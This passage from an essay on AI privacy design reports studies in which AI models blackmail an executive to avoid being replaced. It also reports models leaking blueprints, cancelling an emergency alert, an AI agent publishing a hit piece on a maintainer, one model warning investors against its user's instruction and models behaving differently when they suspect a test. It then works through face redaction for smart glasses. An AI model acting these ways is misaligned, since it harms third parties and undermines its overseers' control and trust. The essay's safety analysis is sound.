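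The researchers also ran versions without the goal conflict, in which the replacement had the same goals as Alex, and control versions without the conflict or the threat of replacement. These are the blackmail rates for six of the models, from 100 runs per model in the two versions with a threat:

| Blackmail rate (%) | Threat and goal conflict | Threat only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 0 |
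| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A small change to the prompt raised Llama's rate in the main version to 12%. Some models used the affair in other ways. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once sent Kyle's wife an email disguised as an automated security alert, and Gemini 2.5 Flash once told the whole company about the affair.

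Anthropic then added instructions, including one not to spread personal affairs or use them as leverage. Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, which is a large improvement but still a high rate.

### How much the artificial setting matters

An obvious objection is that the scenario was contrived. Anthropic acknowledges that it placed the important facts close together and left the models almost no harmless options. It compares the scenario to Chekhov's gun, the principle that a gun shown in the first act of a play must be fired later. The models may have used the secret partly because secrets introduced in stories usually get used.

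A later study, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), supports this explanation. It suggests that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like the AIs in fiction, because its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Other evidence from Anthropic suggests the opposite, that a more realistic scenario might produce more blackmail. Anthropic asked Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. In 500 runs, the model blackmailed 55.1% of the time when it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% when it stated that it was a test. But these figures imply an overall rate between 16% and 30%, depending on what happened in the runs where it gave no verdict. Without the added question, the rate was at least 86%,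 so the question itself greatly reduced blackmail. None of these percentages is a good estimate of how often an agent would blackmail someone in a real office.

Newer Claude models do much better on the original test. Kutasov and colleagues achieved similar improvements by changing a model's training but not its access to information. In tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of chats, in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked about as well.

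A low blackmail rate in testing can be a misleading guide to how a model behaves elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was near zero after training on scenarios that resembled the test, but it misbehaved more than later models in unfamiliar situations. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the blackmail emails activated internal representations of concepts such as fake or suspicious content. According to Lynch and colleagues, the model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of test awareness. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic declined to publish full results from these tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

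### What the affair contributed

Every version of the blackmail scenario in Anthropic's main account includes the affair, so the results don't show how the models would have behaved with a threat and no secret. In the experiment, access to a damaging secret wasn't enough to cause blackmail, since no model did it without a threat or a goal conflict.

Withholding attributes prevents some misbehaviour directly, because a model can't threaten to reveal an affair it has no information about. In Fudenberg and Liang's terms, a hostile adviser can exploit only the distinctions it can make. The affair may also have added to the motive for blackmail. When the models faced replacement by a system with the same goals, some distrusted Kyle's assurances because the affair reflected badly on his character.

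But a model without the secret might do harm in another way, and withholding personal secrets would not have prevented the harm in two other scenarios. In one, all 16 models leaked a military contractor's blueprints to a rival, at rates from 4% to 100%, though they faced no threat of replacement and needed no one's personal information. In the other, which was deliberately far-fetched, most of the ten models tested sometimes cancelled an emergency alert, leaving an executive trapped in a server room to die.

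A useful follow-up would keep the threat and the goal conflict, delete only the emails about the affair, and count every harmful act. If blackmail disappeared but sabotage rose by the same amount, withholding the emails would have protected Kyle's privacy without making the system safer overall.

Deleting those emails is also difficult. In Anthropic's demonstration, the model infers that Kyle is having an affair from a woman's email about finding his tie under her bed. None of the messages mentions the affair explicitly, so a filter that searched for words like "affair" would miss them.

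A language model could screen out personal messages instead. It would have to read them, but it would not need to send email or receive news about its own replacement. The agent handling company business could still act, but it would not have access to the secret. Anthropic recommends comparing what a model can access with what the people it deals with need to know. It also recommends requiring human approval for irreversible actions, which would help prevent both blackmail and the leaking of blueprints.

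### An attack assembled from public information

A February 2026 case showed the limits of controlling what information an agent starts with. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, closed a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who understands each change. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. According to Shambaugh's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (AI Incident Database, 2026), the agent had studied his past contributions and searched the internet for personal information to use against him.

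The agent's anonymous operator later said they ran it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts to protect their own data. This did not protect Shambaugh, whose information was on the web. The agent's instructions also prohibited leaking private information, but the post drew on public material. In his follow-up, Shambaugh estimates a 75% probability that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human posed as an AI.

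A designer could have replaced maintainers' names with labels such as "maintainer 1" and limited the agent's web access to technical documentation. Those measures would have made a personal attack harder to write, although the agent could still have insulted a maintainer by label. Some details in the post were false, and restricting access to real information does not prevent a system from making things up.

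### Systems that know less about people in general

Blackmailing Kyle required one fact about him and a lot of general knowledge, such as that married people tend to hide affairs. Withholding an attribute removes only the fact and leaves the general knowledge in place. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, ask whether advanced AI would be safer if it also lacked much of that knowledge. They use "human model" to mean a system's learned picture of what people want, approve of or would do.

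Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that people can check an AI system's work more reliably when the system lacks information about them. Suppose an AI designs a city's transport network and human experts review the plan. A plan that looks good to the reviewers is fairly strong evidence of a good plan if the AI has no information about what impresses them, but an AI with a detailed model of the reviewers may have produced a plan that merely looks good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such an AI to a student who practises on past exam papers instead of learning the subject.

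If an AI can model its reviewers, their approval could become a much weaker sign that a plan is good. Suppose half of an AI's plans are good and reviewers approve 90% of those. Without a model of the reviewers, the AI gets 20% of its bad plans approved, so 82% of the approved plans are good (45/(45 + 10)). If a model of the reviewers lets it get 80% of its bad plans approved, the reviewers approve more plans, but only 53% of the approved plans are good (45/(45 + 40)).

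Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that knowledge about people makes mistakes more dangerous. A small design error could turn a system that predicts how people respond into one that manipulates them. In a toy example, a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of a system's goal. A system meant to solve puzzles would only fail to solve them, but one meant to satisfy human preferences would work against those preferences.

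People want AI to do things for people, and those things are hard to specify to a system that has no idea what people care about. An AI transport planner without that knowledge might produce fast routes with interchanges that nobody pushing a pram could use. Withholding all information about people is also difficult, because even an apparently neutral task carries some information about whoever set it.

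In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano (2021) considers a model that learns to predict what a person would say instead of answering honestly. Hiding information about people might discourage this, but the model could still learn how people think from the things they make and from being trained to answer their questions. He likens the approach to "security through obscurity", because safety would depend on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system. He prefers methods that work even if the AI has a good model of people.

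Another reply is that people make AI safer by examining and correcting its reasoning, and the AI learns about them from their corrections. A designer who wanted a system with no model of humans would have to give up much of that oversight.

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so designers largely can't keep them from learning about people in general. The argument for withholding such information applies better to specialised systems in fields such as physics or engineering. A designer can still withhold information from a language model about the particular person who will check its work. For example, a model that summarises loan applications doesn't need the reviewing officer's name or past decisions. If it had them, it could learn to write whatever that officer tends to approve.

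### When protection depends on recognising someone

A system that can't recognise people may also fail to protect them. But in some cases the system could use a narrow signal, such as "this person has agreed", instead of the person's identity. The experiments above didn't test such signals, so the following cases are based on reasoning.

Suppose a woman tells a glasses company never to recognise her. If the company used her face to honour this request, it would have to store her faceprint and compare it with every face in view. It could instead recognise nobody by default and let people who want to be recognised send a signal, perhaps from their phones. The glasses would then scan only faces they could match to a signal, and the woman would not have to do anything.

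A person may also refuse to have one particular recording shared. Collins describes a woman who learned that a man had secretly filmed her in an airport lounge. She told him she didn't want the video shared, and he posted it anyway. An app could attach a "do not share" flag to a video without identifying anyone in it, but a man who ignored her refusal would be unlikely to set the flag. The platform would need a way for her to report the video herself.

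A man under a court order to stay away from his former partner might wear smart glasses. A designer could try to protect her by giving the glasses a list of people they must refuse to identify. But if the glasses normally name people, he can infer from a sudden refusal that she may be there. She is safer if the glasses refuse to identify strangers at all, which requires no list.

The signs that someone is misusing a text assistant are usually in the request. The man who wanted his ex-wife's files said whose they were and asked Gemini to hide the source. Gemini helped him even though it had information about who she was. Software could have marked the folders as another person's and blocked the search without revealing her name or health to the model.

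A system that detects a threat can also overreact. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5.5 found that a company founder was misleading investors and warned them from his laptop after he told it to stop. The researchers think refusing to help further would have been safer, because the model might have been wrong. When a signal indicates danger to a third party, the assistant should probably refuse to help and, if a suitable service exists, pass the case to a trained person.

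If a small child is lost in a shopping centre, a camera system could send staff the message "young child, alone" and a location, and staff could then find out who the child is. This depends on the system detecting children reliably, and pedestrian detectors miss children more often than they miss adults.

A search for one particular child is different because the system must identify the child. The narrowest version would load only that child's faceprint onto each device for a limited time, delete non-matches immediately, and report possible matches only to the police. It would still process the face of everyone it checked, and false alarms would be a problem. Suppose the devices check a million faces a day and wrongly match one in 100,000 to any given child. Searching for one child would produce about ten false alarms a day, and searching for 200 would produce about 2,000.

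The designer would also have to control who can add a child to the list. A violent parent could report a child missing after the other parent had taken the child into hiding. The police or a court should therefore verify each case, and a device's owner should never be able to start a search.

### When blindness reduces harm

These cases suggest that withholding an attribute reduces harm only if three conditions are met. First, the harm must depend on the attribute, as the blackmail depended on knowing about Kyle's affair. Second, the attribute must be hard to get elsewhere, which a name usually isn't if the user can save a photograph and run an image search. Third, looking after the person must not require knowing the attribute.

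| Attribute and system | Is it the means of the harm? | Is it hard to get elsewhere? | Can the system protect the person without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive's affair, email agent | Yes, for blackmail | Usually | Yes |
| A stranger's name, smart glasses | Yes, for stalking | No, if the user can export a picture | Usually |
| A maintainer's personal history, coding agent | Yes, for a personal attack | No, if the agent can search the web | Yes |
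| A pedestrian's wheelchair, car | Rarely | No, because it is visible | Often not |
| A missing child's face, search system | Yes, if an abuser controls the search | Depends on who is looking | No |

The affair comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Withholding it is also easiest to justify, because an agent that monitors business email can do its job without knowing about it. The wheelchair meets none of the conditions, so a car that couldn't detect it would prevent very little misuse and would put the wheelchair user at risk.

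When an attribute is easy to get elsewhere, withholding it may still deter casual misuse, as with the built-in button on the glasses. It protects much less against an agent, which can search with almost no effort. A designer who withholds a name from an agent should also restrict the tools it could use to find the name, or assume the agent will find it.

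## A worked decision for smart glasses that send images to a cloud model

This example follows Kestrel, an invented pair of camera glasses for blind and sighted people, from specification to release. When the wearer asks a question, such as "Is there a free seat?", the glasses take one picture and send it to a vision-language model in the cloud, which answers. The pass marks are illustrative, but the performance figures come from published studies unless marked as assumptions.

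Google will launch similar glasses on 10 December that redact nearby people's faces before a picture reaches its Gemini model, according to KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*. Izadi (2026) announced the feature for Google in *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear*. In *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*, Pogorelec (2026) describes the redaction as a design intention for now and advises testing it before allowing the glasses near sensitive material.

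### Setting the purpose

Kestrel's maker starts with the purpose of the glasses, because that determines which attributes are necessary. The glasses describe the wearer's surroundings and read text the wearer asks about. They do not tell the wearer who anyone is.

Google's redaction covers only questions to Gemini, not the photos and videos a wearer saves. Google also bans apps in its store from using the glasses' camera to identify faces in real time, but a wearer could still upload a saved photo to a face-search service. Kestrel therefore has no photo gallery and gives other apps no access to the camera. This will probably reduce sales, since many people buy camera glasses to take pictures.

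Kestrel's maker can't leave bystanders' privacy to its customers. According to the EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), a firm that analyses a picture with other people in it to answer the wearer's question may be a controller under the GDPR. If so, it should not rely on wearers to meet its duties, such as informing the people in view. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers to meet GDPR*, notes that the statement is not binding and reports that the regulators thought a company would struggle to justify training AI on such pictures. The company decides to delete each picture once the model has answered, and to train on none of them.

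### Deciding what to send

The company then considers each attribute separately:

| Attribute | Need | Harm if exposed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, from the face | None, because naming people is not a purpose | Stalking, loss of anonymity in public | Never sent |
| Age band | Sometimes, such as warning a blind wearer about a small child ahead | Singles out children | Coarse signal: "child" or "adult" |
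| Ethnicity | Almost none | Discrimination, profiling | Never sent |
| Expression | Sometimes, such as whether someone is smiling at the wearer | Can reveal distress or pain | Coarse signal: "smiling", "facing you" |
| Mobility aid | Sometimes, such as giving a wheelchair user room | Reveals a disability | Coarse signal: "person with a mobility aid" |
| Text on badges | Only if the wearer asks about it | Reveals a name, often with an employer | Sent only when the question requires it |

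The pixels that show a person's expression and age also reveal their identity. QGVM, the query-guided filter described earlier, would send the whole face for a question about a smile. Kestrel's software, which runs on the wearer's phone, instead blacks out every face. It adds a short line of text, such as "one adult, smiling, facing you", only if the question is about people.

*MIRAGE* (Umair, Dev and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for video. It maps 468 points on a face and reduces them to 12 measurements, including mouth width and gaze direction. The glasses send only those measurements and each person's apparent gender. The system uses gender to generate a synthetic replacement. Kestrel has no such use for gender and doesn't send it.

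A coarse signal can also be wrong, and the cloud model can't check it because it doesn't receive an image of the face. If the phone mistakes a short adult for a child, the model will describe that person to the wearer as a child.

Ethnicity is the hardest attribute to withhold, because hiding the face isn't enough. When a question isn't about a person, Kestrel blacks out everyone's whole body. When someone asks about a stranger's coat, some cues to ethnicity remain in the picture, so the company has to test how much they reveal.

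### Comparing the harm avoided with the answers lost

Zaree and colleagues' results for QGVM allow a rough break-even calculation. Suppose wearers ask 1,000 questions, each about a picture containing one bystander's face that the question doesn't need. Without protection, face-recognition software could match about 989 of those faces. With QGVM it could match about 45, so the filter protects 944 people. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the cloud model, the filter also reduces the number of correct answers by 46, from 911 to 865.

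Let h be the average harm from sending one recognisable face, and v the value to the wearer of one correct answer. Counting only faces, filtering is worthwhile if

944h > 46v, or h/v > 46/944 ≈ 0.049

The harm from an exposed face therefore has to be at least about one-twentieth of the value of an answer. Nobody has measured h. Most exposed faces will never be misused, so h is a small probability multiplied by a large harm. If one face in 10,000 leads to harm as bad as losing 1,000 answers, h is 0.1v. If it is one in 50,000, h is 0.02v. The decision is different in these two cases:

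| Per 1,000 questions | h = 0.1v | h = 0.02v |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided (944h) | 94.4v | 18.9v |
| Value of answers lost | 46v | 46v |
| Better choice | Filter the pictures | Send them unfiltered |

Counting the exposure of other attributes would strengthen the case for filtering. QGVM also reduced the share of unneeded private text an attacker could recover, from 80.2% to 23.3%. If each picture contained one such piece of text, and exposing it did as much harm as exposing a face, the break-even ratio would fall from 0.049 to 0.030.

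The break-even ratio also depends on the cloud model. With GPT-6.1 Sol, filtering loses only about two correct answers in 1,000, which lowers the ratio to 0.002. But Sol was less accurate than Opus on the unfiltered pictures, with 867 correct answers to 911. A company that would otherwise send unfiltered pictures to Opus therefore still loses 46 correct answers by filtering, with either model. The two models did equally well on filtered pictures from this test, and Sol did better on the other main test, so Kestrel's maker chooses Sol.

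It could also hide every sensitive item regardless of the question. In Zaree and colleagues' test, this protected the remaining 45 faces, but Opus answered 289 questions correctly, 576 fewer than with QGVM. Hiding everything is worthwhile only if exposing a face is at least about 13 times as bad as losing a correct answer (576/45 = 12.8).

There may be a way to protect those 45 faces without hiding everything. The filter that hid everything used the same detectors as QGVM and left no recognisable faces, so QGVM probably detected the 45 faces but wrongly kept them. Kestrel never keeps a face, which should prevent most of these errors. The drawback would be limited to questions about faces, some of which may not be answerable from the coarse signals.

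The figures are rough because the test was small, and a loss of 4.6 percentage points is only about nine questions. The calculation also gives every answer the same value. According to KSL, a reporter who tried Google's glasses asked Gemini for a mocktail recipe. A wrong answer to that matters much less than a wrong answer about a medicine label.

A more basic problem is that the harm falls on bystanders, who don't get the answers. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* cites evidence that wearers' willingness and bystanders' expectations differ across situations. The company should ask people who don't own the glasses, as well as its customers, how bad it is to expose a stranger's face. If it asks only customers, it will probably set h too low.

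The law also applies whatever the result of the calculation. Even if h is only 0.02v, sending unneeded faces would be hard to defend as necessary in the EU when a workable filter exists. Kestrel's maker therefore filters the pictures in both cases.

### Setting the pass marks

The company sets its pass marks before testing, so that it can't adjust them to fit the results. Published figures give some idea of how difficult they will be to meet:

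| Criterion | Pass mark | A comparable published result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers overall | At most 5 points below the best model on unfiltered pictures | 4.6 points below, with QGVM |
| Answers kept for each rare but important kind of question | At least 90% | 56.8% for reading private text, with QGVM |
| Attacker's success at inferring identity or ethnicity | At most 5 points above guessing | About 24 points above guessing for identity, from body movement in *MIRAGE* |
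| Bystanders' faces missed | At most 1% | 2.4% of people missed in *MIRAGE* |
| Faces missed in each group | At most 1% in every group | Zaree and colleagues report no results by group |

The rare kinds of question include reading labels, finding a path around someone with a white cane, and noticing a child near a road.

The attacker has to train on Kestrel's own filtered pictures. When Umair and colleagues covered each person with a grey rectangle, a recogniser that had not trained on the rectangles identified people 10.86% of the time, compared with 11.12% for guessing. But another recogniser, trained on the altered body movements that their system sends to the cloud, was right 26.2% of the time, down from 90.25% on unaltered movements but still far above guessing. Kestrel sends single pictures, so the movement attack wouldn't work on it unless the company later added video.

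To be 95% confident of meeting a 1% pass mark for missed faces, the company needs to test about 300 faces per group without a miss (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), or about 775 if the software misses three. Each face should belong to a different person, because 300 pictures of one man reveal little about anyone else. The groups should cover age, sex, skin tone, head coverings and mobility aids.

### One failed test and the redesign

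Suppose Kestrel's first version performs like QGVM. It passes on overall accuracy but scores only 56.8% on reading, far below the pass mark of 90%. A blind wearer who wanted to check a prescription would often get a wrong answer or none.

None of the filters Zaree and colleagues tested would have passed, including one that hid less text by keeping all the text in any region the question needed. On their development pictures, this change raised the reading score by 11.9 points to 67.9%, still far below 90%. It also raised the share of unneeded private text that an attacker could recover from 13.5% to 22.2%. Cropping the picture to the object in question gave a higher reading score, 81.5%, but left 74.9% of the unneeded text recoverable.

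The company therefore has to have the phone, not the cloud model, read text. Kestrel's phone software already reads the text in each picture to decide what to hide. In the redesign, when the wearer asks what a label or badge says, the phone reads it aloud and sends nothing. If the wearer asks a question that needs the cloud model's knowledge, such as whether two medicines are safe together, the phone reads out the relevant words and asks permission to send them without the picture.

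This also changes the decision about badges in the attribute table. The phone can now read a badge without the cloud model receiving the name, although the wearer still hears the name and could search for it later.

The redesign might not work, because software on a phone may struggle with a curved bottle or faint print that a large cloud model could read. The company has to repeat the reading test with blind users, as well as the other tests in case the change has affected their results. Suppose the new version gives the right answer in 92% of the reading cases and still meets the other pass marks. The company can then release it.

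Glasses that pass these tests still need other safeguards. *SAGE* (2026), a study of protected image processing on smart glasses, lists visible recording indicators, rules on consent and storage, checks on which questions to allow, and controls on the answers. Kestrel has a recording light and refuses questions like "Who is that?" before taking a picture. The cloud model also has instructions not to guess a stranger's ethnicity from whatever remains visible.

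### Exceptions and separate custody

After release, an unmasked picture of a bystander can leave a phone only under an exception. The wearer can't authorise one, because the face belongs to someone else. The engineers who would use the picture can't authorise one either.

Suppose a tester reports that the glasses described a short woman as a child, and an engineer wants the original picture to find out why. The engineer applies to a privacy manager outside the product team, who approves or refuses in writing. The company's data protection officer advises on the request but doesn't decide it, because the GDPR requires that officer to avoid conflicts of interest.

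Kestrel's ordinary glasses keep no originals, so for most requests there is nothing to release. The company keeps originals only from test units, for 14 days, and testers use those units only among people who have agreed to take part. The company can't open even these pictures alone. It borrows this arrangement from Umair and colleagues, whose glasses encrypt the image of each person and lock the decryption key so that only a trusted third party can release it. The third party never receives the video, and each key it releases after authorisation works for one person during one stretch of the recording. The company and the third party could still collude to defeat the system, and Umair and colleagues did not test the consent procedure from end to end.

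*From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, recommends secure logs, limited storage and independent audits. For each exception, Kestrel's log records:

- who applied, who decided, and the reason
- which picture and which person in it, by number
- when the third party released the key
- when the engineer deleted the decrypted copy

The log contains no bystanders' names or faces, because it would otherwise become a new database of strangers. A separate team keeps it, and an outside auditor compares it with the third party's own list of released keys. A released key with no matching entry means someone bypassed the procedure.

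The auditor also holds the paid volunteers' traits, which are needed to test whether the software protects each group equally, much as in the arrangement for job applicants described earlier. The engineers send the auditor the code numbers of the volunteers whose faces the software missed, and the auditor returns a miss rate for each group. Because the volunteers give explicit consent, the company should not need the AI Act's special permission to use sensitive data to counter bias.

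### What reopens the decision

The company repeats its tests every six months, and sooner if any of these things happens:

- The cloud supplier changes its model, or a stronger model appears elsewhere.
- The company adds a feature such as video, saved photos or web search.
- A complaint or an audit suggests that the software misses more faces than the tests found.
- Customers start using the glasses in more sensitive places. The EDPB mentions medical facilities, schools and changing rooms.
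- The law changes, or a better filter becomes affordable.

A stronger model can infer more from the same picture even if Kestrel's software hasn't changed. In Zaree and colleagues' location test, Opus placed more than twice as many of QGVM's filtered pictures within 25 kilometres of their true location as Sol did. A company that used Sol both to answer users and as its only test attacker would have underestimated the exposure by more than half. Someone who steals the pictures can use whichever model works best, including one released years later. Deleting the pictures promptly leaves fewer for a future model to analyse.

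Repeating the break-even calculation would not reveal this problem. Suppose a new recogniser can match 200 of the 1,000 filtered faces instead of 45. More than four times as many people are now exposed, but filtering still protects 789, so the break-even ratio rises only from 0.049 to 0.058. If h is 0.1v, filtering still looks worthwhile. The company would notice the increased exposure only by testing the new recogniser against its fixed pass mark.

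If a new cloud model fails a test, Kestrel stays on the old one. If the filter fails, the glasses stop sending pictures that contain people until the company fixes it, and the phone keeps reading text aloud.
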